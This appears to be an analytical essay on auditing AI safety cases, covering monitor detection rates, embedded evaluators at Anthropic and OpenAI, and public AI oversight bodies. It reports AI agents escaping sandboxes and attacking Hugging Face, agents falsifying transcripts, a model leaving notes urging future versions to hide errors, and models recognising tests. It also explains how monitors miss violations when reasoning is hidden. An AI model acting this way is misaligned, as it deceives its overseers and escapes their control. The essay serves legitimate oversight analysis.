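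**Stopping.** In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. It expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. Control Room now cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. That is about 1% of the hour allowed for issuing and checking the alert, and the hour starts only once something has raised the concern. HSE's inspectors found the same problem with fast fire dampers that relied on slow gas detectors.

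The September guidelines tightened the second step so that the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. But once an employee acknowledges it, the run depends on her judgement, and she may be responding at three in the morning after a week of false alarms. Boeing similarly relied on pilots without testing how ordinary crews would react. The drill should therefore be unannounced, and it should measure the time from the planted violation to the model's last output.

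The auditor also has to know what "stopped" covers, because CIOL points out that the underlying research process can keep running after Control Room has cut off the model. She should ask what a program the agent has already started could still do. If Control Room fails, it denies all requests, and she can test that too by asking OpenAI to switch Control Room off.

OpenAI has published some evidence on speed. It replayed the records of the July attack through the expanded monitor, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. A response within an hour would have been quick enough in that case. But OpenAI expanded the monitor after the attack, so the replay tested it on an attack OpenAI already knew about. A new incident in September provides better evidence, although it is only one case. A person was reading the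 alert at most 18 minutes after that breach. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not released independent results for the 35 seconds or said how many false alerts have stopped a job.

### How many tests support a claim of 99%?

Suppose OpenAI stated in a safety case that its monitor catches 99% of violations (an invented figure). An auditor plants 100 violations, and the monitor catches them all.

The formula for sampling valves gives a monitor that misses 3% of violations a 4.8% chance of passing all 100 tests (0.97¹⁰⁰). The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 3%, three times what the claim allows. A monitor that misses 2% would pass all 100 tests 13% of the time. She needs about 300 tests without a miss to support the claimed 99% detection rate with the same confidence.

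| Planted violations | Missed | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 473 | 1 | 1.0% |

The auditor should set the number of tests in advance. Otherwise, a developer that gets one miss in 300 tests can keep testing until the results look acceptable.

The tests have to run through the whole system. If each of three automated stages passes on 99% of the real violations that reach it, the three together pass on only 97% (0.99³), so certifying each stage separately would not support the claim. The case also needs a limit on false alarms, because a monitor could catch every violation by flagging everything. If a monitor checked a million actions a day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, staff would get 100 false alerts a day, each with a 30-minute deadline.

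When violations are rare, an auditor can hardly find the monitor's misses by reading unflagged transcripts from real runs. If one unflagged transcript in 10,000 contained a violation, an auditor who read 300 would have a 3% chance of finding any. Planted violations avoid this problem because the auditor knows how many there are.

But the 300 tests support the claim only if they resemble the violations that would happen in real runs. Suppose the auditor writes ten scenarios and runs 30 variations of each, and the monitor either always catches a given scenario or always misses it. Then she has effectively done ten tests, and ten passes rule out only miss rates above 26%. Or suppose 5% of real violations are of a kind nobody thought to plant, and the monitor catches half of those and all of the others. It would pass all 300 tests but miss 2.5% of real violations.

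### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a valve, an AI model may behave differently if something in the task reveals that it is being tested. This weakens the evidence in two ways.

A model that recognises a test of its own conduct may behave well because of it, so a low rate of violations in testing is weak evidence about real runs. Recognising a test can also make the monitor look more reliable than it is. To plant a violation, the auditor might ask the model to commit one, and the model might then do so openly and explain it in its written reasoning. OpenAI says that a model which writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one which doesn't. Suppose the monitor catches 99.9% of open violations but only 80% of those with nothing incriminating in the reasoning. If all the planted violations were open, it would have a 74% chance of passing all 300 tests, but it would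 miss one in five real violations of the second kind.

Running more tests, even 3,000, would give the auditor a very precise miss rate for open violations but no information about other violations.

OpenAI's threshold for models that recognise tests is useful if the auditor sees the measurements behind it and not just the result. Those measurements will probably be too low, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. To make the tests harder to recognise, the auditor can plant violations inside ordinary work and add recordings of real incidents. She can also put more weight on controls that do not depend on what the model believes about its situation, such as a cluster with no internet connection, which an engineer can check directly. If none of this is possible, OpenAI should narrow the claim to "99% of violations in tests", and its executives should base their decision on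 that narrower claim.

### What established practice would add

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare AI safety cases with those of older industries. Habli is one of the York researchers who admitted that the evidence for safety cases is poor, so he is not simply promoting the method. They mainly object that most AI work treats a safety case as a justification for release, written after development. The developer tests the finished model, finds nothing dangerous and concludes that it is safe. An aircraft, they argue, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and testing is only one step among many.

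OpenAI's guidelines, which came six months later, partly address this by requiring the case to exist before the training run goes ahead. However, they cover only RL training, and Feakins and colleagues object to splitting a case by stage because the stages affect each other. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, deals mainly with models it has released, and the November account adds a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and then to the public. An auditor needs to check whether the evidence from each stage reaches the reviewers at the next. If reviewers of a release do not learn that the model kept hacking its rewards in training, they are in the same position as the FAA engineer who did not know what the FAA's own test pilots knew about MCAS.

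Feakins and colleagues also suggest that AI developers could borrow hazard logs, which are running lists of hazards with the action each one needs. The Nimrod's log was badly incomplete, but anyone who opened it could see that. They consider AI developers well placed to keep such a log because developers already publish much of the raw material in their test results and reports on individual models. Deciding what goes into it is harder. Mowshowitz wants OpenAI to count an incident whenever a model attempts a violation, even if a control blocks the attempt or the model abandons it. I think he is right. An agent that tries to escape its sandbox and fails is the same kind of warning as the Nimrod's fuel leaks. The count also matters outside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI and that its attorney general called the Hugging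 Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

Residual risk is the risk that remains after every control has been applied. In established practice, a named person accepts it or pays to reduce it further, and the reasons are recorded. Feakins and colleagues mention research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, which reduced scheming (a model secretly working against its developer) from over 10% to under 1%. Someone has to decide whether the remaining rate is acceptable. Feakins and colleagues think regulators and users should take part in such decisions along with developers. Hugging Face, which bore the damage in July, had no part in them.

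The largest gap in OpenAI's guidelines may be the safety argument itself, since they mostly list practices. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, says a safety case must go beyond a checklist of good practices and explain why they make the system safe enough. Mowshowitz thinks a developer could follow all of OpenAI's guidelines and still not have a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model, although he considers them far better than what existed before.

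### Who could review such a case

Buhl and colleagues divide the work into writing the case, reviewing it and deciding. They name three main challenges: the capacity to review, immature methods, and the lack of any reliable way to show that much more dangerous systems are safe. The last two also add to the reviewer's work. An HSE assessor can consult a guide on corrosion, but someone reviewing a claim about a monitor must judge whether the test method is sound before judging the result.

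In their own illustration, the developer must keep the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million a year. Supporting that claim from experience alone, at 95% confidence, would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. Testing can therefore settle little, and a reviewer must judge the claim almost entirely on the argument.

Offshore inspectors and aviation assessors could still use much of their skill. They know how to trace a hazard from the case through a control to its performance standard and records, and they would notice that OpenAI's 35 seconds start after the slow part. They can interview an on-call engineer, and they would ask which version of the model the tests covered, as an attentive reader would have asked about Boeing's revision numbers. Feakins and colleagues also expect hazard analysis, hazard logs and structured arguments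 to remain useful. Computer security specialists could already answer most of the question about records.

Knowledge of how equipment wears out applies poorly to models in training. A pipe corrodes over years, so last year's thickness reading is still some guide to this year's. Training changes a model on purpose, so a monitor that caught everything at one point in a run may miss things a week later. Feakins and colleagues also doubt that formal methods, which prove mathematically that software meets its specification, can work for large neural networks. The reviewing team therefore needs people who have trained such models. They have to recognise a task that rewards cheating, judge whether the model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing, and design tests that the model will not identify as tests.

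That last job could take up most of the team's time. If one specialist can write ten realistic, distinct violations a day, which is a guess, writing the 300 needed for one claim about one monitor would take 30 working days. The specialist may have to replace many of them for the next model, which could have learned to recognise the old ones.

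## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some of the people who can design such tests work for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its systems and staff. Both companies agreed voluntarily, though under political pressure, and they wrote very different terms.

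### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports that describe the dangers of its models and why it thinks those dangers are under control. METR reviewed a pilot report in 2025 using unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. It tried to mark every conclusion that rested on evidence the public could not see.

Anthropic's February 2026 report had a section on the risk that AI will automate AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the section relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a survey of how staff used the models. Anthropic published only summaries of the results. METR saw some of the underlying evidence, partly through other work with the company, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave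 it out of the report.

These were desk reviews with interviews, much like the assessment of an offshore safety case before acceptance. METR also did something closer to a site visit. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic. METR reported in March 2026 that the attacks had exposed several new vulnerabilities. A reviewer who had only read a description of those systems would probably have missed them.

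OpenAI's terms were stricter at the time. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could read the model's raw written reasoning, but it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. A company that can block an evaluator's post can keep a bad result from the public, no matter how much access the evaluator has.

### Six days at OpenAI

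After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI invited three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, to investigate how the agents had behaved. OpenAI first planned the inquiry for two days. The researchers pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days on site (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

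The outside evaluators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, mostly about what the agents did and why. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach went, or whether the planned repairs were any good. The inquiry therefore left out most of the controls, which an auditor of a safety case would have wanted to see first.

The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on a hidden message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down. They also had to ask OpenAI for data rather than search its systems themselves.

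For the first two visits, the evaluators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, they received a much broader set and tested whether it was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the set for the action that had written each one. They concluded from this that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. This is a good audit method because it checks one record against another, and it works even if the developer has chosen the data.

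The investigators could not have read all the transcripts in their 18 person-days on site. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Even at one million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 32 working years to read 1,300 of them.

The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data when it drew an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators expected there were other errors they had not caught.

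Sol was also one of the models that had carried out the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but could not rule it out and were not confident they would have noticed. They also found that agents had faked small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts. An auditor in this position is relying on a model involved in the attack to read records that other agents involved have partly falsified. Using a different developer's model for part of the reading would reduce the problem, if OpenAI gave that model access to its data.

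METR's standard policy is to take no payment from a company for an independent assessment, but it depended on OpenAI for the means to do this work. It accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI also raised the limit on how fast METR could use them tenfold over the three visits, without which the analysis would have been much slower.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, but the investigators could say whether it had removed something important. They stated that it had not, except where noted in the text. METR needs good relations with developers, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They wrote that this had affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. HSE's inspectors don't face this pressure,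 because oil companies can't refuse their inspections.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September to admit embedded evaluators. The negotiations were difficult. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A later Reuters story, carried by CNA as *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, quotes a source as saying that Anthropic had become more open during the talks.

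Anthropic announced the result on 15 October. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks. Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models are off limits. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it generally tries to share such details when they matter enough.

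METR may publish its views on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic has no veto, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. This protects readers fairly well, because they can learn that METR objects to a redaction even if they never see the removed information.

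METR's six are the only evaluators on these terms. Anthropic has three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Who |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; redactions open to public challenge | Nobody named so far |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | As in tier 2 | METR |

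SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. When "independent evaluators" are said to have examined Anthropic, their tier matters, because a tier 1 evaluator cannot publish a finding that Anthropic rejects.

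Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants four qualities in an evaluator: expertise, independence, enough access and freedom to publish. Expertise includes knowing how a test can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. Independence means holding no stake in Anthropic and not relying on it for money or operations. METR also keeps its embedded team apart from its other researchers who work with Anthropic, and those researchers cannot see the team's work.

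### Four assessors at OpenAI

After Amodei's promise, Sam Altman pledged that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. Ten days later, OpenAI published seven principles for assessors. One was that assessors should give OpenAI time to fix the problems they found before publishing them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers often give companies such time so that attackers cannot exploit a flaw before it is fixed. A delay makes less sense when the finding is about the company's conduct, because waiting does nothing to fix that conduct.

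OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Each has its own task.

**Apollo Research** will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Its six-person team will work inside OpenAI for four months.

**METR** plans two assessments. In one, it will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including any that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities within the run and can sample intermediate versions of the model, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and the monitor's records. METR and OpenAI have a preliminary agreement on the other assessment, which will test the monitoring.

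**Transluce** will examine the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training and look for gaps and possible improvements, according to ITPro.

**Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models during training to help find and correct bad behaviour. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings.

Goodfire's role differs from those of the other evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Helping OpenAI debug its models is useful, but a company that does this would be a poor choice to audit those models, since it would be checking its own work.

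Apollo's terms are the most detailed, and they differ from METR's at Anthropic in almost every respect except the size of the team.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four agreed claims about specific models and periods |
| Staff | Employees can share information as with a colleague | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest others |
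| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds because it is technically infeasible, a security risk or intellectual property |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes its own conclusions in two reports |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions |
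| Reply to redactions | METR can say they were unjustified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is hard to check from outside because most of what an assessor would want to know about a training run is also intellectual property, so OpenAI can nearly always give a permitted reason for withholding it.

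### Apollo's four claims as a safety case

Apollo will test four statements about whether OpenAI's models subvert the controls on them, much as an auditor tests the claims in a safety case.

| Claim | Evidence to examine | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave models no incentive for subversion | Training data, rewards, records of OpenAI's interventions | Tasks that rewarded a model for hiding something |
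| Strong tests do not provoke subversion | OpenAI's results; Apollo's own tests on versions of the model | Models that recognise the tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | Monitoring records and flagged behaviour | Attempts that the monitor missed |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Written reasoning; the monitoring systems | A model that acts without writing down its intention |

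On a bowtie diagram, the claim about training concerns a control that prevents the hazard, and the claim about detection concerns one that limits the harm. The other two claims offer evidence, from testing and from experience, that the controls are working.

The claims also depend on each other. Suppose models made five attempts at subversion inside OpenAI over the period. A monitor that catches 90% of attempts would almost certainly flag at least one. A monitor that catches only 10% would have a 59% chance of flagging none (0.9⁵), so a clean record would be very weak evidence that no attempts occurred. Apollo therefore needs to establish how well the monitor detects subversion before it can conclude much from the absence of alerts. It will address the two questions together in its second report.

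There is already some evidence against the claims for earlier models. UA.News cites OpenAI's finding that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes for its future versions, advising them to hide errors from users. It also mentions earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI in which models behaved differently when they knew they were being tested. Apollo can ask whether OpenAI removed whatever rewarded the notes and whether OpenAI's monitor would now catch them.

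The four claims lack several parts of a full safety case. They have no performance standards, such as the share of subversive reasoning that the monitor must detect, so Apollo will have to judge what counts as "detectable" or a "strong" test. They don't cover the sandboxes from which the July agents escaped. They also don't amount to a claim that a model is safe enough to train or use, and a developer could satisfy all four and still have a system that is dangerous for some other reason.

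Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. She says companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Apollo's four claims are a start on the first problem, but they don't solve the second, because Apollo has to develop the measurement while it carries out the audit.

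### Does OpenAI's access match Altman's promise?

Many safety researchers think it does not. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Ordinary employees can talk to each other and read OpenAI's internal Slack messages every day, but she said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the Slack messages.

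If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Boeing's certification engineers similarly had to report on their conversations with the FAA. An engineer who thinks a monitor is failing may keep quiet if the company will learn that she raised it. Von Arx points out that employees help an assessor find her own blind spots. The missing Slack messages could help too, because they show what staff worry about when they are not preparing an answer for an assessor.

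Apollo also can't publish what it learns from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. A rule like this is reasonable, since an employee may be wrong or repeating gossip, but it lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of remarks that would embarrass it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

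Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams, and that Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers OpenAI has approved in advance. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the magazine criticises come largely from the companies' own announcements. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. METR had said that outside researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee studying the same question.

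OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and ask OpenAI to confirm things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to the tools and models most important for checking its safety claims.

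The reply does not address the critics' question. Deep access to a model may be all that Apollo needs to test whether the model recognises a test, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether staff ignored an alert. Altman had also promised access like an employee's, which Anthropic gave METR a month earlier. Mowshowitz similarly says the programme does not meet the commitment, though he is glad of it and thinks OpenAI picked good assessors. He hopes OpenAI will treat the pilot as a bridge to something better.

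### The Forum's minimum conditions

As OpenAI said, embedded evaluation has no official standard, but the company did have a proposal to measure itself against. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed two months earlier, sets five conditions.

1. Evaluators are independent. The developer does not own or govern them, they have no other significant business with it, and no payment depends on what they find. They control what they write.
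2. Each developer admits several organisations with different expertise, and they can say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators can disclose their methods, findings and terms of access. They can speak freely to the company's board. Redactions are limited in time and protect only critical interests, such as security or customers' privacy.
4. The developer cannot retaliate over an unflattering finding, for example by suing. Funding is secure enough to survive one.
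5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who assess similar risks, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

Anthropic's terms for METR nearly meet the last of these conditions, except on model architecture. They are weaker on variety, because METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. OpenAI has the variety, with four organisations working on different problems, but falls well short on access. Goodfire's work for OpenAI's researchers also fits poorly with the first condition.

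The funding condition may be the hardest to meet. A charity that refuses developers' money needs other funding, and a firm that accepts their money needs some assurance that its next contract does not depend on the findings of its last report. NOPSEMA avoids both problems by charging the offshore industry a compulsory levy.

Some signatories, including the chief executive of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff, have a stake in the conditions because evaluators would like more access and firmer funding, although all of them signed in a personal capacity. But Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and many academics with no role at either company signed the same list, and most of the conditions resemble what offshore and aviation regulators came to require after accidents.

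### Are these people like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision. A large bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider, so regulators station examiners inside it to spot dangers before they harm the public. Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect.

The security specialist Jacob Krell thinks the comparison with bank examiners works against Anthropic. Large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process, he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Six evaluators with employee-level access will receive as many documents as employees do, and he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the reading. He wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable.

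A rough calculation supports part of his complaint. Six people working 200 days a year provide 1,200 days of work. The inquiry at OpenAI used 18 days on site to answer seven questions about one incident, with AI agents doing most of the reading. METR's team could therefore carry out dozens of inquiries of that size in a year, or examine a few important controls in depth. It could not follow every training run and also design its own tests. The FAA had 24 engineers overseeing Boeing's certification unit and still missed the changes to MCAS, so a team of six has to choose carefully what to examine.

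The difference in powers is larger and would remain even if METR sent sixty people. A bank examiner works for a public authority. The bank doesn't choose her and can't send her away, and if it ignores her, the authority can order it to change its practices. METR is at Anthropic by agreement. Anthropic chose METR, specified in writing what it may see, and decides whether to admit anyone else.

METR can tell the public directly what it finds, whereas bank examiners' reports are generally confidential, so depositors rarely learn what an examiner thought of their bank. Being able to speak publicly matters more for METR because it has nobody else to tell.

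### When a developer rejects a finding

Suppose METR concludes that a monitor at Anthropic misses too many violations to justify continuing a training run, and Anthropic disagrees. METR can publish its conclusion and any evidence that isn't redacted, and can say if it thinks a redaction was unjustified. Apollo could publish a similar conclusion about OpenAI, perhaps with less of the evidence. OpenAI's protocols include a procedure for disputes and a period for responsible disclosure before publication. Neither METR nor Apollo can stop the run, order a repair or refuse permission to release the model.

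Publishing the evaluators' findings can still have an effect, because customers, journalists, courts and legislators may act on them, and a developer that has praised its evaluators' expertise will find it awkward to dismiss their findings. This works best when outsiders can understand the findings and there is time for a public argument, but a training run could finish before the report appears. The evaluators can also resign in protest, which would draw attention to the problem but end their access.

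The White House Accord on Super Intelligence offers another route. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026, and OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of its commitments. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In principle, if executives ignored an auditor's finding, the auditor could take it to the committee, which could overrule them. Neither METR nor Apollo can do that alone, which is why the Forum wants evaluators to have direct access to boards.

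But the directors on such a committee also have a duty to the company, and the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, as NDTV Profit reported when the companies signed it. If the board sides with the executives, the evaluator's only remaining recourse is her right to publish.

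## Public AI bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union

METR can publish what it finds at Anthropic, but it cannot make the company act. A government could give its own evaluators that power. Britain, the United States and the European Union each have a public body whose staff can test frontier models, but only the EU's can order a developer to act.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models by agreement with developers. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The figures in the table come from Mint's opinion column *AI oversight*, the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) on ABC News, and an official reply to a member of the European Parliament, reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s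 AI Office*.

| | AISI (Britain) | CAISI (United States) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About £66 million a year (September 2026) | $10 million a year (November 2026) | More than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit (June 2026) |
| Access to unreleased models | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | Can require access to a model for an evaluation |
| Powers over developers | None | None | Can demand information, evaluate, order changes and fine |
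| Who can redirect its work | Ministers | The Commerce Department and the White House | The Commission, within the AI Act |

### A well-funded institute that has to ask

The British government gave AISI £240 million in 2025, according to Mint, enough to last about three and a half years at the institute's present budget. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in The Straits Times. Spread over the same period, the new money would raise the annual budget by about half.

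That should help AISI recruit. According to an old, undated article in European Business Review, AISI had more than 150 staff when the AI Office had only about 30 people working on the AI Act, but Britain had no AI law for AISI's staff to implement.

AISI tests the most powerful models before release, and in 2024 its researchers helped write a safety case template for arguing that a model is not capable of serious cyberattacks. But developers do not have to send AISI a completed safety case, and AISI cannot require them to hand over a model, open their monitoring records, repair a safeguard or delay a release.

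Testing before release also comes too late for some dangers. The July attack on Hugging Face happened during one of OpenAI's internal tests, and the September breach happened during training. An evaluator would have needed access to OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring records to judge the controls that failed, and would have learned little about either from testing the finished model.

The British government has budgeted £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Wijk and colleagues could read the July agents' transcripts only because OpenAI invited them, so the unit will need a similar invitation or a law that lets it demand such records.

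The trade association techUK asked the government to give AISI more money, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) calls AISI a genuine source of technical expertise. Industry support is a good sign that AISI's tests are useful, but companies also have less to fear from a body that can't punish them.

Public bodies may also depend on developers for computing. The same budget includes a biosecurity initiative, separate from AISI, which gets £165 million from the government, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). According to techUK, OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in model credits and access, so the two companies could contribute more than the government. Officials who rely on this support may hesitate to offend either company.

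### Three heads in four months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that by May CAISI had voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, a description that an independent evaluator would not usually give of its job.

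CAISI's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of AISI's budget. At $200,000 a person, the figure assumed earlier for the FAA, it would pay for 50 people and nothing else. The six-day inquiry at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, so 25 such inquiries would cost CAISI's entire annual budget. Hatheway writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to private companies, which pay salaries that universities can't match. A small public body also has difficulty matching those salaries.

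Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI in April 2026 and lost the job within days. The White House asked him to resign after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with the company, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

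A government can reasonably worry that a director may have to judge a former employer. Victoria's safety regulator dealt with this by barring officers from assessing safety cases they had worked on. But if the White House rejects everyone who has worked for a leading developer, it excludes many of the people who know how to train and test advanced AI models.

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, left in July after three months. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), a Commerce Department official said the post had been interim from the outset. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head, and CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

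### The halt to CAISI's reports

In early June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that set up a voluntary testing programme for frontier models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials then told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect, according to the Journal's unnamed sources. White House officials had already told CAISI to take down an announcement about its work with Microsoft, Google and xAI.

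Accounts differ on how much work CAISI had to stop. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, writes in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the spring and could not even communicate with other agencies. The Journal's sources said that CAISI was still evaluating models internally and coordinating with agencies. Ball was passing on other people's reports and may have meant an earlier period, so the halt to publication is better supported than the stop-work order.

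White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that many agencies contributed to Trump's AI agenda and were working closely together, and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. She did not explain the halt. The reason may be security, since a detailed assessment of how a model attacks computer systems could help criminals. But CAISI could withhold the dangerous details, as METR's terms at Anthropic allow.

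In August, Congress began asking about the missing reports, but CAISI had not resumed them by November. By then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about this and instead pointed to its new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

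Some people think working more closely with the president could bring the center more prominence and money. Critics fear that officials could soften its findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would do such work. Now that the reports have stopped, the public cannot check whether anyone has changed a finding.

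Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, wants a law that makes CAISI a permanent part of NIST. That would make it harder for a president to close the center, but a president could still replace its head. The Deepwater Horizon commission addressed the same weakness in the offshore safety agency by proposing a fixed term for its director. Congress could also set a fixed term for CAISI's head and require the center to publish its results.

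### Approval without published criteria

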